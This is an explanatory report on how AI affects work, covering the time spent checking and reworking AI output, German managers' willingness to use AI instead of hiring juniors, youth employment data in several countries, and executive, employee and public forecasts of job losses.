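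A job advert that mentions prompt engineering may refer to only a few minutes of work a day, and AI is taking over some of that work. Newer models understand vague requests better and ask when something is unclear. AI agents write and revise many of their own prompts. People still have to decide what they want and explain it, but this is an ordinary part of a job, as it is for a manager briefing a colleague, rather than a separate occupation.

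The sceptics' case is strongest for prompt engineering. The skill may help someone get or keep a job, but there is no sign that it creates enough hours of work to make up for lost tasks. A student who trained only to become a prompt engineer in 2023 would have found very few vacancies.

### Quality assurance

Quality assurance includes checking AI output, correcting it, and redoing it when correction is not enough. Demand for this work comes from errors and the consequences of missing them. If workers' own reports are roughly right, it takes up the most time of the four kinds of work.

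*Measuring the Real Value of AI*, by the software company Workday, draws on a November 2025 survey of 3,200 people. In it, 85% of employees said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, and Workday calculates that rework uses up 37% of the time saved. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes another survey, which found that AI saved about 11 hours a week but that checking, fixing and rerunning took more than six. In a survey by the software company Zapier, people who use AI at work spent about 4.5 hours a week revising its output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. Only 2% said they usually had nothing to revise.

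These figures are far above the hour or so a week that Danish chatbot users reported saving in 2024. AI has improved since then and people use it for more of their work, but the surveys also reached different groups of people. Workday and Zapier sell business software and have an interest in the subject. In ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, a Zapier engineer said the most successful companies had invested in training, context and "orchestration tools", which Zapier sells.

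A tool can be useful even if its output needs a lot of rework. In *Survey*, Mousicos (2026) reports that, among the smaller firms surveyed, those that spent longer reworking AI output also reported larger savings. This is probably because they used AI more.

People are also bad at estimating how long such work takes. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data in *Counting the Bandages*. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, and they misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. After a colleague reviewed the work, they spent 14.9 minutes per task on corrections where AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes where it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Those tools are now out of date, and METR's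 follow-up in late 2025 suggested that AI saved time. But the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how long they spend on rework.

### A 60-minute task with checking

A simple calculation shows how oversight uses up part of a saving. In this illustrative example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. AI does it in 5 minutes, a person checks the result for 20 minutes, and one output in ten is so poor that the person has to redo it by hand. The expected human time is 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 minutes. (The machine's 5 minutes do not count if the person does something else in the meantime.)

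Without errors or checks, the software would have saved all 60 minutes. It saves 34 because oversight takes 26. Only 20 of those 26 minutes are spent on a new task, and the other 6 go to the part of the old task that the software failed to do.

The next table varies the error rate and the checking method, and assumes that a person finds every error in the outputs they check. In the last row, a second program checks every output and passes 15 in 100 to a person, including 8 of the 10 faulty ones.

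| Case | Checking (minutes) | Redoing (minutes) | Total human time (minutes) | Faulty outputs let through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faulty, person checks all | 20 | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| 1% faulty, person checks all | 20 | 0.6 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1% faulty, person checks one in five | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 10% faulty, software checks first | 3 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 2 |

Better AI saves little human time if a person still checks every output. A tenfold fall in the error rate saves only 5.4 minutes per task. Savings are large when people stop checking everything, either because errors have become rare or because software does the first check. To keep employment at its old level, a firm that needs 26 minutes of human time per task has to sell about 2.3 times as much as before, and one that needs 4.1 minutes has to sell almost 15 times as much.

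*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, applied the same arithmetic to real work. It collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the results of people and AI models without knowing which was which. As Lijo restates the figures, an expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review an output. GPT-5, then a leading model, took about 4.5 minutes and beat the human expert 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every output and redoes the other 61%, the average task takes about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as by hand. Current models would do much better, but as long as a review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect and instant model could make the work only 3.7 times as fast.

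People would not go on checking for as long when errors become rare. Lijo models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error:

checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / *q\**)

Here *k* is the average time needed to find an existing error, *q* is the share of faulty outputs, and *q\** is the share below which checking is not worthwhile. In his example, *k* is 5 minutes, a missed error creates 600 minutes of later work, and a caught error takes 10 minutes to repair, so *q\** is about 0.85%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of outputs are faulty, for less than a minute if 1% are, and not at all if 0.5% are. Where a missed error has worse consequences, as in medicine or a large tax case, checking is worthwhile at much lower error rates.

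A firm can safely stop checking outputs only if it knows the error rate. Lijo calculates that it would have to check about 350 outputs in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%. Much quality assurance work may therefore consist of testing whether the firm still needs to check outputs, and this work ends once the firm finds that it doesn't.

### Software that checks software

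Lijo also tested whether AI can do the checking, and found that the result depended on the error rate the model was given. One model wrote short briefs with nine figures from company accounts, and he inserted errors into some of the briefs. A second model checked them and could look up the original figures. When he told it truthfully that 30% of drafts were faulty, no wrong figure got through. When he told it that only 3% were, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after the check.

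In the same experiment, the first model made no mistakes in 140 briefs when no errors were inserted, although it was the smaller and cheaper of the two. Checking its work with the second model more than doubled the cost and corrected nothing. But copying figures from accounts is an easy task with clear answers. On GDPval's more open-ended tasks, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time in 2025, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A firm may want a person to make the final judgement on tasks where experts often disagree, however capable the software is.

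### Whether firms will pay for checking

The need to check AI output creates work only if somebody pays for the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing output falls much faster than the cost of verifying it, so competition pushes firms to use unchecked output. An experiment with management consultants, which Lijo also reanalysed, shows how this can happen. On a task that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with AI took 26 to 31 minutes and were right 60% to 71% of the time. They finished early rather than using the time they saved to check their answers.

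Existing staff may also absorb the extra checking. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, looked at ICLR, a large machine learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. Since 2021, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper. But since 2022, reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident in them, which suggests that less effort goes into each review.

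A few people have checking as their main job. Data annotators label examples and rate answers for AI developers, and PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that they are on LinkedIn's 2026 list of the fastest-growing jobs. The list ranks occupations by growth rate, so a job can rank high even if few people do it. In most firms, the person who would otherwise have done the task handles quality assurance as part of their job.

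If checking were already replacing lost work on a large scale, occupations that mostly involve judging should be growing faster than those that mostly involve producing. Gan scored all 19,265 tasks in the US government's database of occupations on whether they involve judging or producing. White-collar occupations with more producing have grown more slowly since 2012, and that pattern did not change after 2022. The gap is also mostly between broad families of occupations, with little difference within them. The figures fit a long shift towards judgement that AI does not appear to have sped up so far.

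Quality assurance is the work most likely to replace some of the lost tasks. It is already common, takes hours a week, and will last longest where errors are serious and answers are hard to verify. But it almost always takes less time than the task it replaces, since otherwise a firm would gain little from the software, and the amount needed shrinks as AI improves.

This work also depends on people who can recognise a mistake. Gan points out that many of them learned to do so as juniors, by writing drafts and getting some wrong. If firms give those drafts to AI and hire fewer juniors, they will have just as many experienced checkers at first. Any shortage would appear only years later, when the juniors they didn't hire would have become senior, so the data cannot yet confirm or refute it.

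## German managers: use AI or hire a junior employee

A firm that needs more routine research or data entry can hire a beginner or use AI. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked German managers how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring. Their answers depended on the kind of task. Almost a third of the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and a quarter expected the same for experienced people.

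### Standardised and complex tasks

ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, mails a one-page survey every quarter to the heads of German firms with at least five employees. In mid-2026 it contacted 11,748 firms and received usable answers from 1,435, or about 12%. Just over half of these were in the information economy (IT, media and knowledge-intensive services such as tax consulting), and the rest were manufacturers. The median firm had 38 employees. Two thirds of the respondents used AI themselves at least several times a week.

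Rost and Stephany registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned each firm to one of two versions of the questionnaire. Both asked the manager to imagine a long-term need for extra capacity for tasks that entry-level employees typically do. One version described standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as data maintenance, simple research and recurring customer enquiries. The other described tasks that require professional judgement, knowledge of context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

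Managers then rated how likely their company would be to use AI for these tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee, and how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically. The table shows the average ratings for standardised tasks and the estimated effect of complexity, adjusted for differences between firms.

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Standardised tasks | Complex tasks | Effect of complexity |
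|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of a junior | 3.21 | 2.67 | −0.54 |
| Importance of human review | 4.32 | 4.47 | +0.15 |

For standardised tasks, the average manager was only slightly more likely than not to prefer AI. The paper doesn't report the share of managers who chose each answer, but the averages and the spread of answers allow a rough estimate. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 40% of managers would have marked 4 or 5 for standardised tasks and about a quarter for complex ones. Managers could tick a separate box if their company already used AI instead of hiring for such tasks, and only 7.6% did so for standardised tasks and 4.8% for complex ones.

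Each manager saw only one of the two descriptions, so managers couldn't tell that the researchers were comparing them. But saying that a task requires "professional judgement" is close to saying that a person has to do it.

Managers who reject AI for a complex task may not want a junior employee either. They may think the task is too difficult for a beginner, and the question did not mention hiring someone experienced, sharing the work among existing staff or leaving it undone. The experiment is therefore good evidence of when managers see AI as a substitute for a junior employee, but weaker evidence of when they would hire one.

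Experience with AI was about as strongly related to the answers as complexity was. Firms that used two more of the six kinds of AI application on ZEW's list scored about half a point higher on willingness to use AI instead of a junior. Rost and Stephany did not assign AI use at random, so enthusiasm for AI could explain both why firms used more of it and why they were more willing to choose it over a junior. Difficulty in finding beginners had no clear relationship with the answers, which suggests that these managers do not see AI mainly as a solution to a shortage of applicants.

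### Hiring forecasts to mid-2028

Before reading about the imaginary tasks, the managers said how they expected the availability of AI to affect the number of people their company hired over the next two years. The table leaves out firms that generally had no need for the group in question.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
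| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Most managers expected no effect on entry-level hiring, and most of those who expected a decrease thought it would be slight. The average answer implies that only about 7% of firms expected a large one.

These are percentages of firms, not of jobs, so a few firms that plan to hire many beginners could offset small reductions at many others. That seems unlikely here, because large firms were the most pessimistic. Among information-economy firms with at least 100 employees, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners.

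Expectations also varied with firms' revenue. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected it to fall again, 41.9% thought AI would reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms without a clear trend in either direction. Some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway, while others may be turning to AI because they need to save money. But a weak economy cannot be the whole explanation, since about 40% of the 150 firms with growing revenue also expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI. Another 11% of these growing firms expected to hire more.

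### Why the tax advisers' plans did not change

German tax advisers did not change their hiring plans after reading an official score of how much of their staff's work machines could do. This is consistent with the ZEW survey because the two surveys measured different things. Brüll and colleagues measured only the effect of reading the score, whereas ZEW asked managers to estimate the whole effect of AI. Suppose an owner would have hired five people without AI and now intends to hire four. She would report a decrease in the ZEW survey. In the experiment by Brüll and colleagues, she would enter four both before and after reading the score, unless it changed her mind.

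The managers in the ZEW survey also answered more than a year after the tax advisers, when AI could do much more and most of the managers used it regularly. Their firms were larger, nearly half were manufacturers, and most had neither the tax firms' regulated fees nor the same shortage of clerks. Some tax consultants probably took part in the ZEW survey, but Rost and Stephany do not report the consultants' answers separately.

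We therefore cannot tell whether tax advisers have become more pessimistic since 2025 or would have given similar answers to ZEW's question all along. Almost two thirds of ZEW's managers expected no effect on entry-level hiring, so the two groups may differ less than the headline results suggest.

### More oversight without more senior staff

About two and a half times as many firms expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff as expected it to increase it. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced people, because somebody with expertise has to judge what AI produces. The managers did consider human review very important, even for standardised tasks.

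One explanation is that experienced employees already do this work. Suppose a senior employee spends ten hours a week reviewing two juniors' drafts. If AI writes the drafts instead and reviewing them still takes her ten hours, the firm needs two fewer juniors and no additional seniors. AI may also do some of her other tasks, which would give her more time for checking.

Managers can also call oversight important in a survey without having to pay anyone to do it. The forecasts are therefore evidence against oversight creating additional senior jobs, at least at these firms by mid-2028. Oversight could still take up a lot of working time, and without that work, managers might have expected an even larger fall in experienced hiring.

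### Young workers' employment so far

The managers' forecast for beginners resembles what has already happened in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, a payroll processor. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest.

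Starting from 100, employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell to 89, while employment in the rest grew to 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the three economists describe young people's employment in exposed occupations as 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The 19% gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, since those already in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, so the gap does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

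Critics have offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth.

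| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little of it. The remote work measure comes from Lambert and Schindler. In their own study, according to Rost and Stephany, accounting for remote work did weaken the link between AI and lower junior hiring.

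Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Demand for young graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at the work they do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is similar in jobs that do not require a degree, so education is unlikely to explain all of it.

There is strong evidence that young people have fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, but estimates of AI's contribution range from most of the gap to none of it. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

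French data show a similar pattern. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,500 occupations by Banque de France and researchers at the business school HEC. It reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference was smaller among older workers. Fewer permanent contracts ended, too. When people stay in their jobs, firms have fewer posts to refill, so hiring can fall sharply without a similar fall in employment.

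In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. In coding-intensive jobs, the hiring rate for workers of all ages fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

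In an earlier study for the same agency, Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others. However, the Bank measured the change since 2019, so some of it may have happened before ChatGPT.

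German evidence would best test German managers' forecasts, but so far it is inconclusive. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Arntz and colleagues of employment among people aged 20 to 29, which accounted for remote work and the recession. Employment was somewhat lower in occupations exposed to AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Arntz and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the recession. In Denmark, too, young people's share of employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere.

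Rost and Stephany also cite an International Monetary Fund study of job adverts in 110 economies, whose results are closer to what the managers expect. After ChatGPT's launch, adverts fell in occupations exposed to AI relative to other occupations, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

### Four reasons to hire fewer beginners

Rost and Stephany distinguish four ways AI could reduce demand for juniors, each with different consequences for the juniors firms still hire.

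AI may make each junior so productive that a firm needs fewer of them for the same output. Rost and Stephany argue that this would reduce demand for juniors whether the tasks are simple or complex, so their experiment seems to count against it. But the experiment hardly tests this explanation, because they asked about using AI instead of a junior, not about juniors who work with AI. Figures for computer programming fit the explanation better. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, notes that employment in this sector has fallen in France and the United States over the past two years, while value added has risen. However, these figures would look much the same if AI had replaced some programmers completely.

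The experiment more directly supports the idea that AI takes over the simple tasks juniors usually do, because managers were clearly more willing to use it for those tasks. American payroll data also support this idea. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to it from those in which they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in delegation went with about 10 points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. They found no such decline in occupations where people mostly worked with the AI.

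Junior jobs may also become more demanding. If AI does the data entry, a new recruit may have to deal with difficult customers from the first week, and firms will look for beginners who can already do that. Rost and Stephany did not ask what firms expect of new recruits, but they cite research on software jobs by Westby and colleagues, who found that junior vacancies declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's launch. In the remaining junior adverts, employers asked for more experience and stronger problem-solving and communication skills.

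Finally, experienced employees may now supervise AI instead of juniors. The managers' answers only partly support this explanation. They considered human review slightly more important when tasks were complex, but they did not expect to hire more people who could do it. They expected a smaller reduction for experienced staff than for beginners. In the American data, employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster in occupations where people mainly work with AI, which is also consistent with this explanation.

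Of the four, the replacement of simple tasks has the best support. A firm could still experience all four at once, for example if it gives routine drafts to AI, has a senior employee check them, and expects its one remaining junior to handle clients.

### How beginners become experts

Like Gan, Rost and Stephany warn that firms which give juniors' routine tasks to AI may later lack experienced people.

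The managers may not have been thinking about the long-term consequences of not hiring when they answered. Rost and Stephany had planned to ask them early in the questionnaire how important beginners were for developing future skilled workers and managers, but moved the question to the end because it might have brought those consequences to mind. Such a reminder might have made the managers less willing to use AI. The paper does not report their answers to the question.

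Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why training could become harder just as it becomes more important. AI may replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and from mentors. Young people's employment declined in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Graduates start work with mostly codified knowledge and need a job to acquire tacit knowledge, but fewer employers will hire them if AI makes codified knowledge less valuable.

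Even a firm that foresees a shortage of experts may not train any. It would have to pay a junior through years of low output, and a competitor could then hire her away. Hiring experts who are already trained is cheaper for any one firm, but the industry will still run short if no firm trains beginners.

Firms might find other ways to train people. Some routine tasks teach little, and a junior who spends less time copying data could start on difficult cases sooner, with AI's help. Rost and Stephany cite research in which less experienced workers gained the most from generative AI. But those gains were in how much people produced with the tool, and a junior who writes better reports with AI may not have learned to judge whether a report is sound.

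The industry may also need fewer experts. The managers already expect to hire fewer experienced people. If AI learns to do the tasks that now require judgement, firms may never need the experts that untrained juniors would have become. The shortage would be worst if AI took over beginners' work quickly but remained unable to do experts' work for another ten or twenty years.

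## Executives, employees and the public: forecasts of jobs lost and gained

More of the German managers expected AI to reduce their hiring than to increase it, but a firm can hire fewer people without shrinking much. Suppose a firm with 100 employees usually hires ten people a year to replace those who leave. If it hires only nine, hiring falls by 10% but employment by just 1%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, instead asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their total number of employees over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three.

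### Little effect so far, some cuts to come

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed existing panels between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the American, British and German panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. In the American and British panels, staff confirm each recruit's position by telephone, and respondents are not paid. The researchers see this as an advantage because, according to research they cite, impostors can make up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of such specific groups.

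Executives chose one of five answers, from a decrease of more than 5% to an increase of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller ones as 2.5%.

| | No effect on jobs, past three years | Average effect on jobs, past three years | Expected effect on jobs, next three years | Expected effect on sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% of firms | −0.09% | −1.2% | +2.3% |
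| Britain | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | smaller decrease | +0.9% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | increases and decreases equally common | +0.9% |
| All four | more than 90% | about zero | −0.7% | +1.4% |

Most firms (63%) still expected no effect on future employment. Another 18% expected a small decrease and 8% a large one, which leaves about 11% that expected an increase. The average expected change of −0.7% depends heavily on the size the researchers assigned to large changes. If the firms that expected a large decrease meant 15% on average, the average across all firms would be about −1.3%.

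Yotzov and colleagues translate the 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. On the executives' own answers, this is probably too low. The average weights each country by its number of responses, and Germany, where executives expected only a small decrease, supplied about 2,500 of them. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, so the American forecast of 1.2% would by itself mean about 1.9 million fewer jobs. (Both calculations include public employees, although the executives spoke only for firms.)

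Executives expect sales growth to offset some of the job losses from higher productivity. If a firm's sales stayed the same, a 1.4% rise in sales per employee would reduce employment by about 1.4%. Executives expected only half that decrease because they also expected AI to raise their output by 0.8%. If many of them were counting on the same customers, though, total job losses would be larger than their answers imply.

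Yotzov and colleagues point to the executives' good record as forecasters. In some 40,000 earlier forecasts of employment one year ahead, firms that predicted one percentage point more growth than others grew about half a point more. The executives therefore know something about their firms' future, but forecasts of AI's effect are much harder to check than forecasts of total employment, because nobody can count the people a firm would have employed without AI.

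### American executives and American employees

In December 2025 the researchers asked about 3,000 American workers the same questions. On average, the workers expected AI to increase employment at their own employer by 0.5% over the next three years, while American executives expected a 1.2% decrease. In a firm with 1,000 employees, that is five more jobs according to the workers and 12 fewer according to the executives. The executives' overall average of −0.7% covers four countries, so comparing it with the American workers' forecast understates the disagreement.

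| Expected over the next three years | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Sales per employee | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Total sales, calculated from the two rows above | about +1% | about +1.4% |

Compared with executives, employees expected AI to save less labour and bring in slightly more business.

Employees' forecasts could average +0.5% even if most employees didn't expect growth. For example, 60% might expect no change, 30% a small increase and 10% a small decrease.

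The employees also did not work for the surveyed executives' firms. Some may have been teachers or government staff, whose employers are not in the executive panel, so part of the difference could come from comparing different kinds of workplace.

### Why employees might be more optimistic

Employees thought AI had had a moderately positive effect on employment over the past three years, while American executives reported a tiny decrease. Employees have an obvious reason to hope that AI will not eliminate jobs where they work, but hope is a weaker explanation for a mistake about the past than for an optimistic forecast. A chief financial officer knows how many people are on the payroll, whereas most employees have to guess, based partly on what they happen to notice.

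Employees are more likely to notice when their firm hires someone to manage its AI tools than when it decides not to hire a junior employee. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment said that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If American firms plan to do the same, many of their employees will see few signs of the reduction.

Executives also know about unannounced plans and budgets. This can explain why employees do not expect cuts, but not why they expect growth. Most executives expected no effect on employment, so they were not withholding plans for cuts.

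The two groups may also have had different technologies in mind. The researchers asked employees about their use of generative AI, which for most people means a chatbot. They showed executives a list that also included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and the executives expected data processing to be the most common use within three years. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot sees it as a tool that helps her, while her employer may be thinking of a system that handles invoices without her. Differences in personal experience with AI probably don't matter much, because American executives used it for about 1.7 hours a week and employees for about 1.8.

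The executives may be the ones who are wrong, since they seldom do the tasks that software would take over and could easily underestimate how long it takes to check and correct its output. Yotzov and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. An information experiment could test them by telling some employees what the executives at their own firm expect. If those employees then became as pessimistic as the executives, missing information would be the main reason for the gap.

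### How the survey changes the employers' answer

Australian executives were the most positive about employment, with 16% expecting AI to increase it and 16% expecting AI to reduce it. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labour-market rules may explain why German and Australian firms expect smaller effects than American and British ones. Weighting may also contribute, because the averages for the other three countries give larger firms more weight, while the Australian average counts every firm equally. Larger British firms expected deeper cuts than smaller ones, and if the same is true in Australia, weighting firms by size would make the Australian forecast more negative.

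Surveys that ask identical questions less than a year apart can also give quite different results. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a 1.4% reduction. The latest of these answers date from January 2026. Earlier surveys by the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Dallas, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, had found only modest effects on employment up to 2024.

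Expectations also differed between industries within a country. British hotels and restaurants expected AI to reduce employment by 1.8%, and wholesalers and retailers expected a 2% reduction. Information and communications firms expected the largest gains in sales per employee, at 2.8%, while hotels and restaurants expected much smaller gains. The combination of job losses and small productivity gains in hotels and restaurants resembles the effect of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", of which a self-service ordering screen would be an example.

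Wording can make a far greater difference. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the consultancy Mercer found that 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. In the four-country survey, only 26% expected AI to reduce employment at their firm, even though they were looking three years ahead and a longer period should produce more such answers. The most likely explanation is that "job cuts" and lower employment are different things. An executive who expects to close ten posts in customer service and open ten in sales expects job cuts but no change in employment. Mercer's respondents may also have worked for larger companies, where executives tend to be more pessimistic.

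A survey about headcount can miss employers who plan to retrain their staff. Most of the German tax advisers, for example, planned training or investment related to automation. An owner who teaches a clerk to check the software's work, without changing the number of employees, would have to answer "no effect", although the clerk's tasks have changed considerably.

### What the public expects over 20 years

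Members of the public are far more pessimistic than executives, but researchers usually ask them about the whole country and a much longer period. Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to more jobs, lead to fewer jobs or not make much difference in their country over the next 20 years.

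Across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure, TechSpot reports. Each figure is a separate median, so they do not add up to 100%. "Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the countries. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected fewer jobs. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer.

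Respondents in South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, with 76% expecting fewer jobs, followed by those in the United States with 71%. Australian executives, however, were the least pessimistic of the four groups in the business survey. These results are compatible, because a manager may see no reason to cut her own staff by 2028 and still believe that Australia will have fewer jobs in the 2040s.

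People in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect fewer jobs, as Southern (2026) also notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries fear for white-collar jobs, which are more common there. Uncertainty probably also explains part of the difference. Within many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. A low figure for "fewer jobs" in a poorer country may therefore reflect many people's lack of a firm opinion rather than optimism.

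A different survey found the opposite pattern. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, concern about job losses from AI was highest in emerging economies, led by the Philippines and India, and among the lowest in Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark. On a scale where positive numbers mean that concern prevails, low-income countries scored +7 and high-income countries −20. Expecting job losses is different from being concerned about them. Someone in Denmark may expect AI to eliminate many jobs but trust that she would find another one or receive generous benefits in the meantime, while someone in Manila hoping for a call-centre job may be unsure what AI will do and still be very worried about it.

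Rich countries also differ from one another in ways that do not follow income. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that majorities in most of the nine countries surveyed thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, but people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were generally more negative about AI than those in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

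### American adults and AI experts

Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of US adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, well beyond the margin of error of about two points. The share who expected more jobs was 5% in both years, and the share who were unsure fell slightly, from 16% to 14%. Most of the increase must therefore reflect a fall in the share who expected AI to make little difference.

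Pew reported in 2025 that 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, while 47% of AI experts felt more excited than concerned. The public was also far more concerned than experts about job losses, according to *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*. Some experts were hopeful because AI could automate repetitive tasks. A payroll clerk could expect AI to take over the same tasks but see this as bad news, because they are most of her job.

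The experts know more about what AI can do, which helps them judge how many tasks it will take over. But they have no special knowledge of whether firms will use the savings to expand or how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. Many also earn their living from AI. Their greater optimism is therefore weak evidence that the public is wrong about jobs.

### One's own employer and the country

American employees expected AI to add jobs at their own employer, while most American adults expected it to reduce the number of jobs in the country. If the employees were right, total employment at existing workplaces would rise, at least for three years. People seem to apply a general belief about AI to the economy but not to the workplace they know.

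This pattern is common in surveys, since people often judge their own situation to be better than the country's. News reports about layoffs elsewhere can make the national outlook seem worse than anything people see at work. But the two groups also differ, since Pew's respondents include students, retired people and the unemployed. Pew's question also looks 17 years further ahead, which gives AI more time to improve. An employee could expect her firm to grow until 2028 and the country to lose jobs after that, without contradicting herself.

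When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 about AI's overall impact over the next 20 years, more expected it to be negative than positive, for themselves as well as for society. The question covered every part of life, so someone who expected to keep her job might still have answered "negative" because of false information or the misuse of personal data. Measuring whether people fear for their own jobs requires a separate question. Such fears may influence their training and career plans even when they expect their firm to grow.

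### Jobs that workers say they lost or gained

Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked 1,250 employed American adults about changes that had already happened. He describes the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The table shows their answers about the period since 2023.

| Change since 2023 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job due to AI | 3% | 95% |
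| Found a job that did not exist before the adoption of AI | 6% | 90% |
| Received a promotion they believed was related to AI | 9% | 88% |

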